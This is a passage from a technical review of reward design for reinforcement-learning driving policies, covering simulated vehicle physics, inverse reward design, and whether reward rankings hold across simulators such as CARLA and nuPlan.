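Waymo has not published the routes its drivers were following, either. Using the human's recorded path as the route would reveal what the human did. For instance, if the path stops just before a junction, a car that aims for the end of the path will stop at a red light without having learned anything about lights. V-Max instead generates as many as ten possible routes from the lane map, starting at the lane nearest the car. These routes do not include neighbouring lanes, so a sensible lane change can count as leaving the route, which the navigation reward penalises by 0.6 per step.

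### Vehicle physics

In early experiments, the Tartu cars took sharp bends at speeds that no real car could manage. PufferDrive did not limit tyre grip, so only the reward discouraged this, and only weakly. A car driving through a quarter turn with a radius of 20 metres at 20 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. The turn takes 16 steps. At the highest comfort penalty in the final reward, 0.01 per step, the total penalty is 0.16, which is less than the reward for one waypoint. In a simulator with realistic tyres, a car taking the bend at this speed would slide off the road.

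Sisask and colleagues therefore limited the grip, drawing a different friction value for each car. They also multiplied every steering and acceleration command by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, which the policy could not observe. A command to steer ten degrees might produce nine degrees in one car and eleven in another, so the policy had to adjust its commands to how the car responded. Without the random factors, the cars steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. Gigaflow varies its vehicles in a similar way, but its policy receives the values as inputs.

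The randomization changed which way of driving earned the most under the same reward formula, because a policy that relied on exact steering now sometimes left the road.

*Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) uses two simulators to handle the difference in physics. BeamNG.tech models vehicles as soft bodies and reproduces how they grip different surfaces, while GPUDrive is simpler and fast enough for large-scale reinforcement learning. The researchers collect data on vehicle behaviour in BeamNG.tech, train in GPUDrive, and run the final test in BeamNG.tech. Their reward multiplies progress by factors that shrink as jerk, abrupt commands and distance from the planned path increase. The same commands could therefore earn less on a slippery surface than on a dry one.

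Even how a simulator turns a plan into movement affects the score. Jaeger and colleagues replayed human drives in nuPlan. The drives scored 93.5 with nuPlan's standard controller, which turns a planned path into steering and acceleration, and 96.4 when the simulated car followed the recordings exactly.

### Reading a reward in its original setting

All these repairs depended on someone noticing that a formula no longer did what its designer intended. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes an agent that allows for this possibility by treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in the setting where the designer wrote it.

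The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training setting. If every reward is a weighted sum of features, the assumption becomes

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ denotes the weights the designer wrote, and $w^*$ the weights that express what the designer wants. $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average total of each feature, such as metres driven on grass, when an agent follows the written reward in the training setting. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the written weights which true weights are plausible.

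The paper's example is a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer never thinks of lava. In the test, 5% of the map is lava. The robot encountered no lava in training, so the lava entry in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero and the true weight for lava drops out of the formula. If the robot had no prior reason to favour either value, a weight of −100 is then as plausible as 0. The robot scores each step with the worst of a sample of plausible weights, so it takes a route around the lava.

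In the experiments, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robots had no lava sensor and relied on 50 noisy measurements of each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot could head for lava mislabelled as a target. Planning from the labels also made it harder for the cautious robot to infer which weights were plausible.

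The same reasoning applies to the CaRL reward in nuPlan. In CARLA, a drive ends when the car completes its route, so a larger penalty for crashing after that point would have made no difference. An agent using inverse reward design would treat the size of that penalty as unknown and drive carefully after finishing, perhaps without a survival bonus. It could also treat the stop-sign penalty missing from the Tartu reward as unknown, because the training map did not distinguish stop signs.

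Inverse reward design would not have prevented the detours around red lights or the late crossings. The method assumes that the written reward works well in the training simulator, and the reward allowed both behaviors there, so the agent would infer that the designer approved of them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested only small grid worlds with linear rewards, and the agent must repeatedly solve a planning problem to work out the plausible weights. Planning for the worst also makes the agent avoid anything unfamiliar, whether it is lava or a pot of gold. A car in a new simulator, where almost everything is slightly unfamiliar, could hardly drive at all as a result. The researchers suggest the agent could instead use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer.

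## Does a reward that wins in one simulator win in another?

The reward function that trains the best car in one simulator may not do so in another, even if the trained cars drive well in both. For example, if two cars score 90 and 88 in one simulator and 88 and 90 in the other, both transfer well, but the winning reward changes. Conversely, if every car loses 20 points in the new simulator, the cars transfer badly, but the ranking of their rewards stays the same. Most of the published evidence is about how well cars transfer, rather than whether the ranking of rewards holds.

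### Moving a trained car

Gigaflow's policy is a strong example of one that transfers between simulators. It beat the best earlier results in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without extra training for any of them, while its competitors were each trained or designed by hand for a single benchmark. It also faced unfamiliar traffic. CARLA's vehicles react and change lanes, nuPlan's follow the lane centre, and Waymax's follow the paths of recorded drivers.

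The three benchmarks even use different definitions of good driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan ignores red lights, rewards progress and penalizes hard braking, so running the light can raise the score. A single policy still set records under both sets of rules, perhaps because it made so few mistakes that the size of each penalty hardly mattered. But that policy was trained with one distribution of reward weights (reward conditioning), so its records don't show which reward function is better.

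Charraut and colleagues changed the data within one simulator. They trained V-Max cars with the navigation reward on Waymo recordings, nuPlan recordings or both, using three seeds each. The table gives the cars' accuracy, which is the percentage of drives without a failure.

| Training data | Accuracy on Waymo | Accuracy on nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 97.3 ± 0.3 | 87.7 ± 0.6 |
| nuPlan | 76.8 ± 1.5 | 95.3 ± 0.4 |
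| Both | 96.2 ± 0.7 | 95.4 ± 0.7 |

The cars trained on nuPlan failed in 23.2% of Waymo drives. Collisions account for 7.3 points and road departures for 1.3, which leaves about 14.6 points for red lights, the only other failure counted. The same calculation on nuPlan scenes gives about 0.5 points for red lights. The cars had apparently learned to obey lights as nuPlan records them, and much of the drop in performance may come from differences in how the two datasets represent lights. Cars trained on both datasets did almost as well on each one as cars trained on that dataset alone.

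For CaRL, Jaeger and colleagues instead trained a new policy for each simulator. In CARLA, CaRL scored 64, two points more than the best imitation-trained planner. A rule-based planner scored 73, but it had advance information about which hazard was coming. On nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 in log replay and 90.6 with traffic that reacted to the car, ahead of all earlier learned planners. The design therefore works in both simulators, although nuPlan required adding a survival bonus and making other changes to the reward. The paper gives no nuPlan result for the Roach reward, so it is unclear whether CaRL's reward would also beat it there.

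### Different scenes, different winners

In BehaviorBench, Distelzweig and colleagues compared the same planners on two sets of 1,000 scenes from the Waymo recordings. They picked one set at random. For the other, they chose the most interactive scenes, using features of the recorded drives such as crossing paths, near-collisions, and braking or steering close to other vehicles.

One planner is a policy that trained with PPO in self-play under a simple reward, which covers only goals, collisions and leaving the road. Another is PDM, the rule-based planner by Dauner's group described earlier. SMART imitates recorded traffic, and the last planner is IDM itself. The scoring is the same as in the CounterPlay tests, with zero for a failed drive and up to 100 for comfort and lane keeping otherwise. These are the results in IDM traffic:

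| Planner | Score, interactive | Score, random | Goals reached, interactive (%) | Goals reached, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 46.7 | 58.8 | 80.2 | 92.2 |
| SMART | 27.7 | 47.7 | 34.0 | 58.1 |
| PDM | 24.0 | 63.7 | 24.8 | 67.7 |
| IDM | 15.1 | 55.2 | 15.4 | 57.4 |

The self-play policy scores highest on the interactive scenes and PDM on the random ones. The last column suggests that assertive driving helps in routine traffic too, whereas Distelzweig's group explains the result by saying that it helps only in interactive scenes. On the random scenes, the self-play policy reached its goal far more often than PDM and caused about as many collisions (1.4% of drives against 1.2%). It lost because it drove less smoothly, scoring 26 out of 100 for comfort against PDM's 89. Its reward contained no terms for comfort or lane keeping. If the score had counted only safe arrivals,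 the self-play policy would have won on both sets.

The choice of interactive scenes also puts PDM at a disadvantage. A scene's interactivity score halves if the car can reach its goal without turning or changing lanes, and PDM cannot change lanes. Distelzweig and colleagues criticize an older test set, Test14-Hard, because its designers selected scenes on which PDM performed poorly. Their own method doesn't use any planner's results to select scenes, but it still favours those that PDM is poorly equipped for.

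A hybrid planner avoids most of this trade-off. It follows PDM unless every path PDM evaluates scores zero, in which case it uses the self-play policy. In IDM traffic it scored 48.5 on the interactive scenes and 65.8 on the random ones, more than any planner in the table.

### Different traffic, different collisions

The researchers repeated these tests with eight kinds of traffic. Within each set of scenes, the four planners in the table ranked in the same order with all eight. Their ranking by collisions is much less stable. The next table shows the percentage of interactive drives in which each planner caused a collision.

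| Surrounding traffic | Self-play policy | PDM | SMART | IDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| IDM | 4.0 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| Log replay | 21.2 | 3.1 | 8.7 | 3.6 |

Of the four policies, the self-play policy is the safest when driving among copies of itself and the most dangerous in log replay. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it overfitted to the drivers in its training. It probably learned to rely on other cars making room, which recorded cars never do.

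Planners that cannot react have the opposite problem. Jaeger's group replayed human drives in nuPlan, and these scored 93.5 in the original traffic but 80.3 among reacting vehicles. PDM scored about 92 in both. The same human paths therefore rank above PDM in the original traffic and far below it among reacting vehicles.

Distelzweig's group also tested whether a richer reward makes a self-play policy more robust. They trained one policy with the simple reward and another with the nine-term reward described near the beginning, each for 100 billion steps. At several points in training, they measured how often each policy caused collisions in self-play traffic and in IDM traffic.

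The policies trained with the simple and complex rewards both had few collisions in self-play, where they drove among copies of themselves. With the simple reward, the collision rate in IDM traffic was about ten times as high as in self-play and did not fall steadily with more training. The gap was even larger with the complex reward. Since both rates were low in self-play, the policy trained with the complex reward probably had more collisions in IDM traffic than the one trained with the simple reward.

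This is surprising, because the complex reward penalizes collisions more heavily. It deducts 4 points for a crash at 10 m/s, while the simple reward deducts 1.5. The heavier penalty may have made all the cars in training more careful, so that each car got less practice with drivers who don't give way. The test can't confirm this explanation, because the two rewards differ in both the size of the collision penalty and the number of terms. It does suggest that a low collision rate in self-play is poor evidence that either reward is good.

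Gigaflow's policy also trained in self-play and did well in unfamiliar traffic, which Distelzweig and colleagues attribute to its varied reward weights. But it also trained for ten times as many steps and with varied vehicle physics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

### Is nuPlan's standard test too easy?

The nuPlan scores above come from Val14, a set of 1,118 mostly ordinary driving scenes. Distelzweig's group argues that Val14 is so easy that it can't separate good planners. PDM, which follows its lane and checks for collisions but cannot change lanes, scores 92.1 when other traffic reacts to it, more than CaRL and several other learned planners. A planner with skills that PDM lacks can therefore beat it by fewer than eight points.

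A test like this can hide a large difference between rewards. Suppose two rewards train cars that score the same on 950 of 1,000 scenes, while one car scores 40 points more on the 50 scenes that require negotiating with other drivers. The averages differ by only

$$\frac{50 \times 40}{1{,}000} = 2 \text{ points}$$

A researcher could easily mistake that for noise.

Val14 does separate some planners. Distelzweig's group trained a self-play policy on nuPlan's maps, and it scored 67.2 on Val14, mainly because it drove roughly and came too close to other vehicles. On interPlan, a set of 80 harder, hand-designed scenes, the same policy scored 42.1 and PDM scored 41.7. That difference is effectively a tie, because a single scene can change the average by up to 1.25 points, though the researchers describe it as the policy overtaking PDM. Still, PDM's 25-point lead on Val14 disappeared on the harder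 scenes. Val14 seems to test smooth, careful driving reasonably well but negotiation poorly.

On Val14, a version of CaRL with a reward tuned for nuPlan scored 93.1 in reacting traffic, a point more than PDM. That reward is also the closest thing to a change of winner between simulators.

### A reward that won in nuPlan and struggled in CARLA

For the tuned version, Jaeger and colleagues added CaRL's terms for speed, comfort and time to collision to progress instead of multiplying progress by them. They weighted the terms in the same proportions as nuPlan's score.

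| Reward | nuPlan, log replay | nuPlan, reacting traffic | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (multiplied) | 91.3 | 90.6 | 64 |
| Tuned for nuPlan (added) | 93.9 | 93.1 | Worse in early tests, no figure given |

The added terms can reward a car for standing still. With nuPlan's weights, a safely parked car could collect 11/16, or 69%, of the maximum reward. Jaeger's group says that training in CARLA got stuck at this local optimum.

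In nuPlan, as in V-Max, the car starts at the human driver's speed and may get hit from behind if it stops. It therefore has to drive early in training, and it learns that progress earns more reward. The reward has the same fault in both simulators, but these conditions help the learning algorithm overcome it in nuPlan. Jaeger's group recommends the tuned reward only for maximizing the nuPlan score.

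This may be a real reversal, but the researchers did not set out to test for one. The tuned reward had twice as many training steps in nuPlan, which may explain part of its lead. The CARLA tests were preliminary, and the usual reward differs somewhat between the two simulators. None of the Gigaflow, V-Max, CaRL and BehaviorBench papers reports scores for cars trained with the same set of rewards in two simulators, though other researchers may have done this.

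### The experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would train every reward in every simulator, with several seeds for each combination. The result of each run then has five parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{overall average} + \text{reward effect} + \text{simulator effect} + \text{interaction} + \text{noise}$$

The reward effect is how much better or worse a reward does than the others, averaged over the simulators. The simulator effect is how much higher or lower all the scores are in one simulator. The interaction is what remains of the score for a particular combination of reward and simulator after accounting for these two effects and averaging out the noise. If the interaction is zero for every combination, the differences between rewards are the same in every simulator.

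Here are invented average scores for two rewards:

| | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Reward B | 50 | 86 | 68 |
| Average | 55 | 83 | 69 |

Reward A is one point above the overall average of 69, and simulator 1 is 14 points below it. Without an interaction, A would score $69 + 1 - 14 = 56$ in simulator 1. It actually scores 60, so the interaction is +4. The same calculation for all four combinations gives:

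| | Expected without interaction | Actual | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in simulator 1 | 56 | 60 | +4 |
| A in simulator 2 | 84 | 80 | −4 |
| B in simulator 1 | 54 | 50 | −4 |
| B in simulator 2 | 82 | 86 | +4 |

A would win by two points in both simulators if there were no interaction, but the interaction makes it win by ten in the first and lose by six in the second. With two rewards and two simulators, the winner changes whenever the interaction is larger than the reward effect. Here the interaction is 4 points and the reward effect is 1. The simulator effect is the largest of the three, at 14 points, but it doesn't affect which reward wins.

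Noise makes such a reversal hard to confirm. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 7 points, five seeds per combination give each lead a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7^2}{5} + \frac{7^2}{5}} \approx 4.4$$

A's lead of ten points in simulator 1 is then 2.3 standard errors, and B's lead of six in simulator 2 is 1.4. The researchers could be fairly confident that A's advantage depends on the simulator, but they couldn't be sure that B really wins in simulator 2. They would need about 11 seeds per combination for B's lead to reach two standard errors.

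They would also need to measure the same things in both simulators, such as at-fault collisions and the share of the route completed. Otherwise, a different reward might win only because CARLA's Driving Score differs from nuPlan's score. They would also need to check that the reward terms detect the same events in both simulators, and tune the learning algorithm equally well for every combination of reward and simulator. CaRL used mini-batches of 16,384 steps in CARLA and 4,096 in nuPlan, and mini-batch size alone can change which reward wins.

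Testing every car in both simulators would show whether the cars transfer as well. This doubles the number of tests but requires no more training. It would also show whether a change of winner comes from training or from testing. If A's cars beat B's in both simulators after training in simulator 1, but lose in both after training in simulator 2, the change comes from training.

### Summarizing agreement between rankings

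With more than two rewards, Kendall's $\tau$, which Booth's team used to compare learner settings, can summarize how well the rankings agree. Suppose five rewards rank A, B, C, D, E in one simulator and B, A, C, E, D in another. Eight of the ten pairs agree and two disagree, so

$$\tau = \frac{8 - 2}{10} = 0.6$$

The agreement is fairly good, but the winner has changed. If the second ranking were A, E, D, C, B instead, $\tau$ would be −0.2, even though A would win in both simulators. A designer who only wants the best reward should therefore also measure how many points are lost by choosing in the wrong simulator. In the example with two rewards, choosing A because it won in simulator 1 would give a score in simulator 2 six points lower than choosing the other reward.

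The BehaviorBench scores rank planners instead of rewards, but they show how much $\tau$ can vary. On the same set of scenes, the four planners keep the same order in every kind of traffic, so $\tau$ is 1. Between the interactive and random scenes in IDM traffic, three of the six pairs of planners reverse their order, so $\tau$ is 0.

When there are few rewards, a high $\tau$ can easily arise by chance. Two unrelated rankings of three rewards match exactly one time in six, and two of five rewards have a $\tau$ of at least 0.6 about 12% of the time. Noise also lowers $\tau$, so researchers would again need a baseline from repeating the comparison in one simulator with new seeds. If the original and repeated rankings have a $\tau$ of 0.7, then a $\tau$ of 0.65 between simulators would be little evidence that changing the simulator affects the ranking.

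Extending V-Max's experiments would take little compute and could start to answer this question, at least for a change of data. Charraut's team has already trained cars with all three of its rewards on Waymo scenes and with the navigation reward on nuPlan scenes. Training with the safety and behaviour rewards on nuPlan, with three seeds each, would take six more runs, or 72 to 288 GPU-hours. They could show whether the rewards' clear ranking by progress on Waymo also holds on nuPlan.
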